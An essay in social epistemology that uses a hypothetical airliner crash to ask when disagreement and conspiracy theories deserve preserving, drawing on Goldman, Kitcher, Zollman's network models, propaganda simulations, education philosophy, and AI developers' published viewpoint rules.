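Goldman and Baker (2020), in *Free Speech, Fake News, and Democracy*, add that no controlled experiment has shown an open market of ideas to be the best route to true beliefs, and that people who design systems for finding facts often choose a different approach. Judges admit testimony from eyewitnesses and qualified experts, but not the opinions of passers-by. The US Securities and Exchange Commission restricts what people may say when they sell shares. These comparisons are suggestive, but unlike a trial, public argument isn't limited to one question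 and has no higher court to correct its mistakes.

This removes one reason to be relaxed about false beliefs, though it doesn't show that they should disappear. It should also worry anyone who welcomes agreement too quickly, because if the marketplace of ideas doesn't reliably favour truth, people might end up agreeing on the missile theory.

### Knowing that an argument is wrong without refuting it

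Most of us can't answer the flat-earthers' argument about the Dunkirk lighthouse. Does that mean we don't know that the Earth is round?

Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, thinks we can know that an argument is misleading even if every step seems compelling and we can't find a flaw, because we know its conclusion is false. For example, the ancient philosopher Zeno argued that nothing moves, and people who couldn't fault his arguments still knew that things move.

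Fantl then connects knowledge to action. If you know a glass contains petrol, you should not drink from it. Likewise, if you know an argument is misleading, you should not let it reduce your confidence. *The Limitations of the Open Mind* says that being open-minded towards an argument partly means being willing to be significantly persuaded by it if, after spending time on it, you find the steps compelling and can't locate a flaw. By that standard we should be closed-minded about the lighthouse. Fantl even thinks a lack of expertise can help, because an amateur can reason that a technical argument would probably look convincing to her whether or not it was sound. Her position would change if she learned that experts couldn't find the flaw either.

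This weakens the case for keeping opponents around to make true beliefs secure. It does less to weaken Mill's point about understanding, because a woman who rightly ignores the lighthouse argument still can't explain why the sailors see the light. Fantl's rule helps people keep knowledge they already have but gives them little help in finding out whether they have it. A man who is convinced that the air force shot down the airliner could misuse the rule to ignore the inquiry, and he would have trouble discovering from his own point of view that he doesn't know what he thinks he knows.

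### Theories that work as propaganda

The British philosopher Quassim Cassam gives a reason not to mourn conspiracy theories in *Conspiracy Theories* (2019), where he argues that they are first and foremost a form of political propaganda. He writes "Conspiracy Theories" with capital letters to exclude sober accounts of real plots such as Watergate, which the neutral definition covers. His claim is about what the theories do, so many of the people who repeat them can still be sincere. For example, some people who said that the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School was staged may have believed it, but the story helped opponents of gun control by making the massacre look like a pretext for it.

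If people promote the missile theory to discredit the air force, they will do so whatever investigators find in the wreckage, so the theory's popularity is weak evidence about what caused the crash. Four such theories would add variety to a population's beliefs without adding four honest attempts to explain what happened.

Cassam's account fits some theories better than others. Flat Earth theory doesn't clearly advance any particular political programme, although distrust of scientists may serve several. Governments also produce plenty of propaganda, and propaganda can be true, so a theory's political use gives us a reason to check its evidence but can't replace that check.

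### When errors cancel out

People who value diversity often appeal to a result that the social scientist Scott Page popularised as the diversity prediction theorem. It concerns a group whose members each estimate a number, such as the weight of an ox, and then take the average. The theorem says:

squared collective error = average squared individual error − variance

To derive it, write t for the true value, s for one person's estimate and c for the group's average. Each person's error, s − t, is the sum of (s − c) and (c − t). Squaring it gives

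(s − t)² = (s − c)² + 2(s − c)(c − t) + (c − t)²

Averaging over everyone eliminates the middle term, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. The average squared individual error is therefore the variance plus (c − t)², and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the theorem.

More variety means less error only if the average individual error stays the same, but variety and average individual error usually change together. In the table, the true value is 100.

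| Estimates | Group average | Average squared individual error | Variance | Squared collective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 110, 95, 105 | 100 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 0 |
| 98, 102, 99, 101 | 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 100, 100, 100, 160 | 115 | 900 | 675 | 225 |
| 100, 110, 95, 105 | 102.5 | 37.5 | 31.25 | 6.25 |

Between the top two rows, the variance falls from 62.5 to 2.5, and the group loses nothing because its members have become more accurate by the same amount. If all four said 100, the variance would be zero and the group would still be right. In the third row, one member of that group has moved from 100 to 160. This raises the variance from zero to 675 and makes the group's estimate worse, because that member is now more wrong.

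The last row is awkward for the veritist. It is the same as the first except that the person who said 90 has learned the truth. Her low estimate had been cancelling out someone else's high one, so the group's average gets worse when she corrects it. Complete convergence on the truth loses nothing, but partial convergence can make things worse, at least for a group that acts on its average. A veritist can accept this, since her mistake was useful only while others were making the opposite one.

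Conspiracy theories do not cancel out in this way. The theorem applies only to estimates that people can subtract and average. A theory about a missile and a theory about an insurance plot have no midpoint, and neither is too high or too low.

We could force the example into numbers by asking what probability each person gives the mechanical account. The correct value is 1, since the account is true. Suppose 600 people say 1 and 400 say 0. The average is 0.6, the variance is 0.24 and the squared collective error is 0.16. After the successful inquiry, the variance falls to 0.09 and the error to 0.01. If most people adopt the missile theory instead, the variance falls to about 0.02 and the error rises to 0.95. Nobody can err on the high side to balance the doubters, because no probability can exceed 1. The calculation also treats all four false theories as the same mistake, so it can't show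 whether having four of them is better than having one.

### How much harm do false beliefs do?

A veritist objects even to harmless false beliefs, but the case for giving up a false belief is stronger if it leads people to do damage. The theory that vaccines cause autism is probably the best-studied example. In April 2025 KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, asked parents about three false claims, including that the measles vaccine causes autism. About a quarter of the parents who thought at least one claim was probably or definitely true had delayed or skipped some recommended vaccines for their children, compared with about one in ten of those who rejected all three. This is only a correlation. Some parents may have refused vaccines because they believed the claims, while others may have already distrusted doctors and picked up the claims later.

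The same year, state health officials counted 762 cases in a measles outbreak in West Texas. Two unvaccinated children died. The vaccine is well known to protect against measles, so it is reasonable to blame much of the outbreak on low vaccination. But the case count doesn't show why parents didn't vaccinate their children. Their reasons could include religion or poor access to a clinic as well as false beliefs.

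Experiments give better evidence that misinformation changes people's intentions. In 2021 Loomba and colleagues randomly assigned adults in Britain and the United States to see either misinformation or factual information about COVID-19 vaccines. Misinformation reduced the share who would definitely accept a vaccine by about six percentage points compared with the factual information. Random assignment makes this good evidence of causation, although the study measured only what people said they would do. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) combined experiments of this kind with data on what Americans saw on Facebook. They estimated that vaccine-sceptical posts not flagged by fact-checkers reduced people's intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much, in total, as posts flagged as false. Many of the unflagged posts were accurate but misleading, so removing every false claim might have prevented only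 a small part of the harm.

Political harm is harder to trace. Goldman and Baker imagine a voter who reads that Hillary Clinton had FBI agents murdered, believes it and switches his vote to Donald Trump. They cite a survey suggesting that 75% of Americans who see fake news believe it. But people can believe a story without changing their vote, and Goldman and Baker concede that one can almost never show that a particular falsehood swung an election, because nobody can rerun the campaign without it. They think fake news also does damage by giving citizens reason to doubt that the result reflects an informed choice.

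### Who decides what is true?

The strongest objection to veritism is that it needs a trustworthy judge of truth, as a validity filter does. The missile theory accuses the state. Goldman and Cox acknowledge that the state is a suspect judge, because it may have an interest in the answer and may not be competent to find it.

Relying on experts doesn't remove the difficulty. Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two specialists who contradict each other. She could consult an expert on experts, but then she would need a way to choose that person. Goldman doesn't claim to have solved this problem. He is confident that evolution belongs in schools, but he admits that his confidence rests heavily on trusting some authorities over others, and that defending that choice would be complicated.

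The veritist can reply that everyone relies on some judgement. A government that leaves all claims alone because it expects the truth to prevail is predicting what people will come to believe, and it may be wrong. Goldman and Baker discuss the legal scholar Robert Post, who points out that a scientific journal could not last long if it could not treat any idea as false. Even a researcher who gives every claim equal weight in a diversity score has judged that it doesn't matter whether people have been corrected or deceived.

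This reply is correct but incomplete, because the judgements are not equally risky. A policy of neutrality depends on one broad judgement about how open debate tends to turn out. An authority that removes false claims has to be right about each of them, and each decision is another chance to make a mistake or protect itself. Goldman and Baker try to limit this risk in their proposal to allow penalties for false campaign statements. Courts would leave opinions alone and decide only whether a factual statement was false and whether the speaker knew this or recklessly ignored it. This is narrower than a general power to decide what is true, but judges would still rule on some statements about the people who appoint them.

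A veritist can also oppose controls on what people publish. Goldman describes how British libel law used to require newspapers to prove the truth of what they printed. Judges presumably wanted to prevent false stories, but editors also held back true ones that they couldn't prove in court. In 2006 Britain's highest court gave more protection to responsible reporting in the public interest, and Goldman thinks the change would probably increase true belief on balance. By the same reasoning, a veritist could be glad that the inquiry persuaded 300 conspiracy theorists and still oppose letting the air force decide what newspapers print about the crash.

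## The case for dissent only while a question is open

A community can agree on the truth too early. Suppose that on the morning after the airliner crashed, before anyone had recovered the wreckage, every investigator believed that a mechanical failure was the cause. They would have been right, but only by luck. They would have searched the engines for cracks and ignored the radar records, and if a missile had hit the plane, they might never have found out. On the third view of diversity, some investigators should look for evidence of a missile at that stage, but nobody needs to keep looking once the evidence has ruled one out.

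### Splitting the work

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence supports the phlogiston theory to degree 0.51 and the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry to degree 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all favour phlogiston in the morning and abandon it as soon as they hear the news. Kitcher calls this a badly run community, because he would want chemists working on both theories when the evidence is so evenly balanced.

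His simplest model also works for the crash. Suppose 20 investigators can follow either the mechanical lead or the missile lead. If n of them follow a lead, their chance of solving the crash that way is

p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the lead's chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people help. The first few people add the most. Suppose k is 0.2, and p is 0.6 for the mechanical lead and 0.3 for the missile lead (all three figures are invented). Anyone who only wants the likelier lead will choose the mechanical one, and if all 20 do, they have a 59% chance of solving the crash. If eight of them follow the missile lead instead, the chance rises to 79%, because the last eight people on the mechanical lead added very little.

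Kitcher suggests that ambition can produce something close to the best split. Suppose whoever solves the crash becomes famous, and everyone on the successful lead is equally likely to be that person. Investigators will then move to the less crowded lead whenever moving improves their own chances of fame. With these figures they would settle at 15 on one lead and five on the other, which gives a 76% chance of success.

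None of the five has to believe the missile theory. Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it. He thinks a scientist who cares only about her own true beliefs has little reason to pursue a theory she considers false, but she might do it for the sake of the group. In practice, the people pursuing an unpopular theory have often believed it. Joseph Priestley went on defending phlogiston after nearly every other chemist had given it up. In the 1920s and 1930s the geologist Alexander du Toit defended continental drift, although geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent. Only du Toit was right, but Kitcher thinks both communities benefited from having a stubborn minority.

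The same mathematics implies that the minority should eventually stop. Suppose laboratory tests raise the mechanical lead's prospects to 90%. With 20 investigators, one should stay on the missile lead until its prospects fall to about 2%. This calculation ignores other work she could do, such as investigating a different crash, and Kitcher acknowledges that fields of research also compete for workers.

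For a choice between two theories, he uses a different calculation. The community gains u₁ if everyone has worked on the true theory and loses u₁ if everyone has worked on the false one. If it divides the work and the dispute is resolved, it gains a smaller amount, u₂. Dividing the work is better when

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the two theories and p is the chance that a true theory will overcome its problems if enough people work on it. If p is 0.8 and u₂ is half of u₁, the community should divide its work only while the leading theory has a probability below 0.7. So "while the question is open" might mean until the rival has a 2% chance or only until it has a 30% chance, depending on what the community would gain or lose.

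The second calculation also assumes that only a true theory can overcome all its problems. Conspiracy theories cast doubt on this assumption. Kitcher admits in a footnote that ingenuity can keep a false theory looking plausible. For example, a missile theorist who says that a secret team removed all the fragments has, in a sense, overcome the problem that nobody found any.

### How a community can give up too soon

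Kitcher's investigators know how promising each lead is. In Zollman's 2010 model, scientists have to learn how promising each method is, and they can do so only if somebody uses it.

In Zollman's simulation, each scientist chooses between two methods, such as two treatments for ulcers. One succeeds 50% of the time and the other 49.9%, but the scientists don't know these rates. For each method, a scientist has two numbers, α and β, which work like counts of imaginary past successes and failures, and she estimates the success rate as α/(α + β). Both numbers start at random values between 0 and 4. In each round, she tries the method with the higher estimate 1,000 times, then adds the successes to that method's α and the failures to its β. She does the same with the results of any colleagues she hears from. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checked whether everyone had settled on the better method.

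Luck can easily hide a difference of one success in 1,000. In trials of 1,000 attempts, a method that works half the time will produce fewer than 484 or more than 516 successes almost a third of the time. Suppose the better method succeeds only 480 times in an early trial. Scientists who hear of this will lower their estimates to about 48%, and those who think the other method works 49% of the time will switch to it. Once everyone has switched, nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake.

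Zollman compared a complete network, in which all the scientists see one another's results, with a cycle, a ring in which each sees only the results of two neighbours. Groups in a cycle found the better method more often than groups in a complete network. When he tried every possible network of up to six people, the networks with more connections did worse on average. In a cycle, an unlucky trial misleads at most three people, so others are likely to keep using the better method until its results improve.

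Stubbornness can have the same effect. A scientist who starts with α and β both at 4 raises her estimate from 50% to 60% after seeing eight successes in 12 attempts, but one who starts with both at 50 raises hers only to 52%. When Zollman allowed starting values in the thousands, the complete network became the most reliable, because its members didn't abandon a method after a few bad results and could still learn from everyone. The cycle became less reliable because its members were both stubborn and poorly informed, and many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. He concluded that a community's diversity should be transient.

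His historical example was the peptic ulcer. Doctors had long debated whether bacteria or excess acid caused ulcers. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people, but he had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacteria well. On Zollman's account, the study was so widely accepted that researchers neglected the bacterial theory for decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that *Helicobacter pylori* was the main cause of ulcers.

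This history now looks doubtful. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann searched 162 papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the string "acid". The search covered only English-language papers, but it suggests that most researchers had given up on bacteria before Palmer published. They did neglect a better theory, but probably not because they communicated too much about Palmer's study.

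The ulcer case is also a warning for anyone who wants dissent to end when a question closes, because some researchers probably didn't think this question was open. Radomski and colleagues describe researchers who found bacteria in stomachs during those years, gave them no role in causing disease, and went on believing that healthy stomachs were sterile.

### When does variety help?

Zollman's result about communication holds only in a narrow range of conditions. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran an earlier version of his model with many more settings. With ten scientists, the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. With 100 scientists and a success rate of 50.1%, the cycle always found the better method and the complete network found it 99.12%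 of the time, but the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the complete network.

Less communication helped only with hard problems, in which small groups with little data had to tell which of two nearly equal methods was better. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to respond to a shortage of data by giving scientists less of it. Scientists could instead keep testing both methods, or require a set amount of evidence before dropping one. But Rosenstock and colleagues accept that some transient diversity is necessary, since that result held in all the models they discuss. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, used a different kind of model, in which scientists search for solutions in different ways. He also found that diversity helped only when problems were difficult enough. Finding out why a plane crashed may be fairly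 easy once investigators have the wreckage, while detecting a vaccine side effect that occurs in one child in a million is much harder.

Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, review other ways to maintain variety in such models, including mild confirmation bias, distrust between groups, and even a dominant group's refusal to listen to marginalised colleagues. They think many of these would be impractical or unethical to encourage. Several can also produce lasting polarisation, in which some scientists never give up the worse theory. Wu and O'Connor prefer that funding bodies set aside some money for less promising research, perhaps through a lottery that favours stronger proposals but gives weaker ones a chance.

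Under such a scheme, scientists could agree to test several theories even if they all thought the same one was most likely. A survey of their beliefs might then give a Hill–Shannon diversity of 1 while they continued to research the alternatives.

### Dissent that evidence can't change

The scientists in Zollman's model change their minds if they see enough results. Holman and Bruner (2015), in *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, added a scientist who never does, such as a researcher loyal to industry. His data tend to favour the worse theory, and he shares them with everyone he is connected to. Rosenstock and colleagues note that well-connected communities do better in this model, presumably because each scientist has more unbiased results to weigh against the biased ones. Large trials also help if scientists can ignore results that look too improbable, because bias is easier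 to detect in a large sample.

In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) modelled a propagandist who misleads the people who listen to scientists without interfering with the scientists themselves. They based the model on the American tobacco industry, whose leaders agreed in December 1953 to fight the evidence linking smoking to cancer with science of their own. In 1954, a committee they had set up sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that promoted favourable research and questioned the rest.

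The simulated scientists test an action that is slightly better than the familiar alternative. Policy makers, who start out sceptical, use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs on results from some or all of the scientists. All the results are real, but the propagandist, who sees every one, passes on only those that favour the familiar alternative. Under many settings, the policy makers became almost certain that the familiar alternative was better, even though the scientists became almost certain of the truth.

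A propagandist can use honest studies that mislead by chance. If the better action succeeds 55% of the time and each study has ten trials, about 26% of honest studies will record more failures than successes. With 20 scientists testing it, the propagandist gets about five misleading studies per round. If each study had 1,000 trials, fewer than one in 1,000 would mislead. A propagandist who funds his own research therefore gets the most misleading studies by making each one as small as possible. With money for 1,000 trials, he could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the 450 or so failures.

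Propaganda makes a long debate more dangerous than it looks in Zollman's model. Weatherall and colleagues found that when studies were small and the two actions were nearly equal, policy makers did better if the scientists communicated freely and agreed quickly, because the propagandist then had less time to spread misleading results. So a delay that helps scientists find the truth can also mislead the public. Wu and O'Connor describe a related risk, that when scientists use a variety of methods, companies can fund the ones whose methods tend to give answers that suit the company.

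Even a journalist who does not intend to mislead can cause some of this harm. In another version of the model, a journalist reports one result for each theory in every round, and policy makers accept the truth more slowly. From 1949 to 1987, US regulators required broadcasters to cover controversial topics in a balanced way, and the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that tobacco companies used the rule to get publicity for their research. A chatbot that always offered one study for each side would have the same fault.

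The simulated policy makers are not programmed to question why the propagandist sends them only one kind of study. Real people might be more suspicious. But Weatherall and colleagues have historical evidence that the tobacco industry used similar methods, and their model shows how those methods could work even on people who reason carefully about the studies they see.

*Influence and Seepage* (Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2019) modelled resistance to climate science. The researchers gave simulated scientists the historical evidence of warming as it emerged and let them discuss it. Over time, the scientists agreed that the climate was changing. The researchers then added a minority who resisted the evidence but took part in the discussion. The scientific community still reached the truth, but consensus took longer. When both groups also communicated with the public, the public remained ambivalent.

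### Can anyone identify damaging dissent?

Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, proposed that dissent from a hypothesis damages inquiry if four conditions are all met. The first is that wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences, and the second is that the dissenting research violates established standards. The third is that the dissenters accept more risk to the public in order to avoid risks to producers, such as needless regulation. The fourth is that these two kinds of risk fall largely on different people. Such dissent can hold back knowledge because scientists have to spend time on baseless objections, and some may become afraid to state their findings as firmly as the evidence allows.

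The conditions fit the tobacco industry well, but they don't fit flat-earthers, whose mistake is unlikely to have severe consequences. People who think officials are hiding a link between vaccines and autism meet the first condition but not the third, since they accuse the producers and do nothing to protect them. Biddle and Leuschner did not claim that all damaging dissent meets their conditions, so the vaccine theory could still do damage, but showing that would require a different test.

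In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), de Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that no such test is reliable. Researchers can reasonably disagree about standards and about which risks are worth taking, so a test that relies on these judgements may condemn useful critics. Testing for bad faith is no better, because motives are hard to establish and a dishonest person can raise a sound objection. They would rather work on the reasons people have to trust or distrust scientists. This is a good argument against giving anyone the power to silence dissenters, but it is less helpful to a scientist who can't answer every paper and has to decide which ones deserve a reply.

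That choice may be getting harder. Mother Jones' *A Clarinetist, a High School Student, and Some Climate Deniers* describes a 2026 paper claiming that nearly 4,000 robotic floats, the main instruments for measuring ocean warming, can't show that the oceans are warming. The lead author gave his affiliation as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he had taught clarinet for less than a year. He and his co-authors credited AI chatbots with substantial help in research, drafting and "peer review".

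Henri Drake, an earth scientist, replied that the paper had things backwards, because the network's designers had chosen the number of floats to measure warming as precisely as they needed. The climate scientist Kevin Trenberth called the paper "absolute nonsense" and didn't want to waste time on it. One of the lead author's posts about the paper had received nearly half a million impressions. Drake cites a rule of thumb that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. Mother Jones presents the paper as a sign that AI is making this imbalance worse.

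One paper can't establish that, and the article doesn't measure how much work the chatbots saved. The imbalance would still change Kitcher's calculation, because he counts the work dissenters do but not the work they cause for others. If Drake's rule held for the crash, one full-time dissenter could occupy ten of the 20 investigators. They could ignore her, but as Mill warned, outsiders would then find it harder to tell whether the investigators could answer her.

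### Which model fits conspiracy theories?

On the first day, the missile theory is an ordinary minority hypothesis. Investigators can check it by studying the radar records or looking for traces of explosive, even though it alleges a secret plot. If they have reason to suspect that the air force is lying, they may need to look harder.

Supporters of the missile theory may later behave differently from Zollman's stubborn scientists. If one of those scientists starts with α and β both at 3,500, her opinion of the method has the same weight as 7,000 trials. If she uses the method herself, after seven rounds she will have carried out another 7,000 trials, which is enough evidence to match the weight of her starting opinion. A missile theorist might never reach that point. Suppose he thinks the air force would have made sure the inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. He then expects the same report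 whether or not a missile hit the plane, so by Bayes' rule the report should not change his mind.

His reasoning isn't necessarily foolish, since governments have interfered with inquiries before. He could reasonably ask for better evidence, such as having a foreign laboratory examine the wreckage. But if he decides that the laboratory must be part of the plot too, and says the same about whoever checks its work, he has become like Holman and Bruner's biased researcher. His theory, which deserved an investigator on the first day, hasn't changed, but he no longer allows anything to count against it.

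Whether vaccines cause autism was also an open question until researchers tested whether vaccinated children were more likely to develop it and found that they were not. A parent who asks about a possible side effect may still be raising an open question, especially if the vaccine is new, but not if they dismiss every study as part of a cover-up.

Most believers also differ from the scientists in these models in that they don't collect evidence. A minority opinion helps Zollman's community only because the people who hold it keep using the method they favour and sharing the results. Of the 400 people who doubt the official account of the crash, perhaps a handful will ever look at a radar record. The rest are more like the policy makers in Weatherall and colleagues' model, who learn from whatever other people send them. So, as with Feyerabend's argument, the search for the cause loses little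 when the inquiry persuades 300 of the 400.

The researchers who built the models decided in advance which agents would listen to good evidence, so only experiments on people can show how many real believers would ignore it.

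## The case for sorting questions of fact from questions of value

Once investigators have found the broken bolt that brought down the airliner, the country still has to decide what to do. It could ground every aircraft of the same type until mechanics have replaced the bolts, which would strand travellers and cost airline workers their wages. Or it could let the planes fly until their next service, which would expose passengers to a small extra risk. Two people can accept all the investigators' findings, including the size of that risk, and still disagree about which option to choose. More evidence about bolts won't settle their disagreement, because they differ over how much the extra safety is worth.

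On the fourth view of diversity, disagreement about the cause of the crash should shrink as evidence comes in, but disagreement about the grounding deserves protection. Goldman's argument that nothing is lost when people come to agree applies only to disagreement about the cause. If everyone came to care only about safety, or only about cost, people might stop noticing something that matters.

### Rawls on reasonable disagreement

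In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known explanation of why such disagreements last, even among honest and intelligent people who have listened to one another. He called the causes the burdens of judgement. Evidence can be complex and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter may weigh them differently. Concepts are vague, and people's life experience affects how they apply them, so a retired pilot and a baggage handler who has just lost his job may see the grounding differently. There may be good reasons of different kinds on each side. Finally, no set of institutions has room for every value, so people must choose between things that are all worth having.

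Rawls concluded that free institutions will always produce a variety of religious and moral outlooks, and he didn't regard this as a misfortune. He called it reasonable pluralism, to distinguish it from the variety that comes from prejudice, self-interest or wilful blindness. In his view, only the oppressive use of state power could keep a whole society loyal to one outlook. If a society's values suddenly became less diverse, something might therefore have interfered with people's thinking, whereas the number of theories about the crash could fall suddenly just because the inquiry found the cause.

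Rawls also accepted Isaiah Berlin's claim that there is no social world without loss, because every way of life leaves out some goods that another would have included. If Berlin was right, we can lose something good when a moral tradition disappears, even if a good one replaces it, whereas we would lose nothing similar if the missile theory disappeared.

However, Rawls allowed for reasonable disagreement about facts as well as values. His first burden concerns evidence, including scientific evidence, so on his account investigators could reasonably disagree on the first day about the cause of the crash. He thought citizens debating basic political questions should rely on scientific conclusions only when they are uncontroversial, but he gave no detailed test for when that is. He also wanted to know how people with different religions and moralities could share a constitution, not which beliefs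 a society should try to keep.

### What should teachers treat as controversial?

Teachers need a more definite test, because they have to decide whether to present a question as open or tell pupils the answer. The British philosopher of education R. F. Dearden proposed one in *Controversial Issues and the Curriculum* (1981). He wrote that a matter is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it without those views being contrary to reason. He used "reason" to mean the public knowledge and standards of evidence that people have developed by a given time, so a question that is open in one century can be closed in the next.

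The rival rule is that a matter is controversial if many people disagree about it. This rule is attractive because anyone can apply it by taking a survey, and no authority has to decide who is being reasonable. Dearden objected that a group could then make any question controversial by asserting a contrary opinion, regardless of evidence or consistency. Under this rule, the tobacco industry's campaign would have made the dangers of smoking controversial by persuading enough people to doubt them, and schools would then have had to present the question as open.

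Michael Hand defended Dearden's rule in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008). He argued that schools exist above all to teach children to think and act rationally. A teacher who presents a question as open when the evidence has settled it gives pupils a false idea of what the evidence supports and of what evidence can establish. In the crash example, a teacher following Dearden's rule would explain the broken bolt and then hold a debate about the grounding. Under the rival rule, the teacher would also spend class time on the missile theory, since 40% of the public doubts the official account.

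Hand applied the rule to morality too. In *Should We Teach Homosexuality as a Controversial Issue?* (2007), he examined the arguments that gay sex is wrong, found that they all failed, and concluded that schools should teach that it is morally acceptable. He didn't think it was relevant that many parents disagreed. Hand would therefore protect disagreement about values only where the arguments leave a moral question open, although people often describe proposals like his as protecting such disagreement in general. This makes his position more consistent than a simple division between facts and values, but it gives more power to whoever assesses the arguments.

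Hill–Shannon diversity resembles the rule that Dearden rejected, because it counts whatever people believe. A validity filter resembles his own.

### Rules already in use

Wikipedia's editors have worked with a rule of this kind for years. Under the site's neutrality policy, they should represent the significant views published in reliable sources, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources. They should not give a view more space because it is popular with the public or with editors. The policy's example is the article on the Earth, which doesn't mention modern belief in a flat Earth because only a tiny minority holds it. A separate guideline covers fringe theories, which depart significantly from the mainstream of their field. Editors should not make these theories look more accepted than they are. Other articles on the site explain what flat-earthers believe and what is wrong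 with it.

Editors judge sources instead of weighing the evidence themselves. This works well for factual questions on which experts publish a great deal, but less well for moral questions, because a moral view can have millions of adherents and few published defenders. An article on mandatory vaccination that gave each view space in proportion to its share of the academic literature would mostly reflect what academics think.

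OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has adopted a similar ideal in its *Model Spec* (2025), which mainly instructs its models how to behave. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the aim of "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources", which is much like Wikipedia's. The instructions depend on the type of question. *SpecAlign* (2026), a paper on training models to follow written specifications, lists them in wording that matches OpenAI's. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should emphasise the positions with "the strongest scientific support". If the user wants an opinion on anchovy ice cream, it should chat and respect individual tastes. On whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". But if asked whether genocide is justified or slavery should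 be legal, it should state clearly that these are wrong.

So OpenAI, like Hand, treats some moral questions as closed, namely those that concern fundamental violations of human rights. The company itself decides which questions qualify, although OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that it drew on public input for a revision in September 2025. In August 2026 it also clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". This matters for conspiracy theories because a user may ask why the air force hid the missile without asking whether there was one.

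In each conversation, the model has to work out whether it faces a question of fact or of value, and models don't follow their instructions perfectly. *SpecEval* (2025) used an automated pipeline to turn the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 test prompts, then used language models to judge the responses of 16 models. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT, scored 79% on average. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation.

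Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour that the company wants from its Claude models, says Claude should try to represent multiple perspectives where there is a "lack of empirical or moral consensus". By this test, both factual and moral questions can be open or closed. But the passage doesn't specify whose consensus counts. If every investigator accepts a crash report that 40% of the public rejects, there is a consensus among experts but not among the public.

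Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence, even if that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. A Wikipedia editor who distrusted the sources would have to find better ones, but Claude may weigh the evidence for itself. That could help when a theory's supporters accuse the officials who issued the report on it, but it also makes one company's model the judge for an enormous number of people. Anthropic recognises this danger, noting that Claude could affect society far more by nudging people towards its views than a single person could by doing the same. It wants Claude to help people reason well without causing "a homogenization of views", though it still expects Claude to say that some claims are false.

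Two other parts of Anthropic's approach would preserve access to views that Claude doesn't assert. On political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to be able to describe each side in terms that side would accept. Businesses that build on Claude can also turn off its usual balance, for example to give students one-sided arguments for debate practice. Such practice is close to the "contrivance" that Mill wanted from teachers.

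Fortune (2025) linked its report on Anthropic's political even-handedness to the Trump administration's campaign against what it calls "woke AI". In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that set two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the principles into contracts, collect documentation from suppliers and update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. The officials who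 buy the software therefore partly decide where the line between fact and value falls.

The president's order already names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma, and counts unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. Yet researchers can test whether employers are less likely to call back applicants with certain names when their CVs are otherwise identical. Whether to call such a pattern racism is a further question. An official who treated both questions as ideological would mistake a testable claim for a matter of political taste, which the principle of truth-seeking should prevent.

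Some AI researchers study pluralistic alignment, the design of systems that serve people with different values. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues describe a model that would respond to a question with the whole range of reasonable answers. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. The first test is close to Dearden's rule, and the second is close to the rule he rejected. Under the second, the missile theory would count as reasonable once enough people believed it. Sorensen and colleagues separately define correct answers as those that people can verify conclusively or that almost everyone accepts. A designer could use this category to treat a question as settled, but would have to decide what to do when a large minority rejects a verifiable answer.

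### One slogan, four claims

Suppose a man says that laws requiring vaccination, perhaps before a child can start school, are a plot to control us. He could be making at least four claims, and the proposal would treat them differently.

| Part of the complaint | What he may mean | What would help to decide it | What the proposal recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The vaccine does serious harm | Trials and health records | Let disagreement shrink as evidence accumulates |
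| Intention | Officials secretly want power over people | Documents, testimony and officials' later conduct | Let disagreement shrink, but keep investigating while evidence is missing |
| Trust | Health officials don't deserve belief | Their record, and a view of how reliable they need to be | Divide the claim again |
| Liberty | The state shouldn't force medical treatment on people to protect others | Moral and political argument | Protect disagreement |

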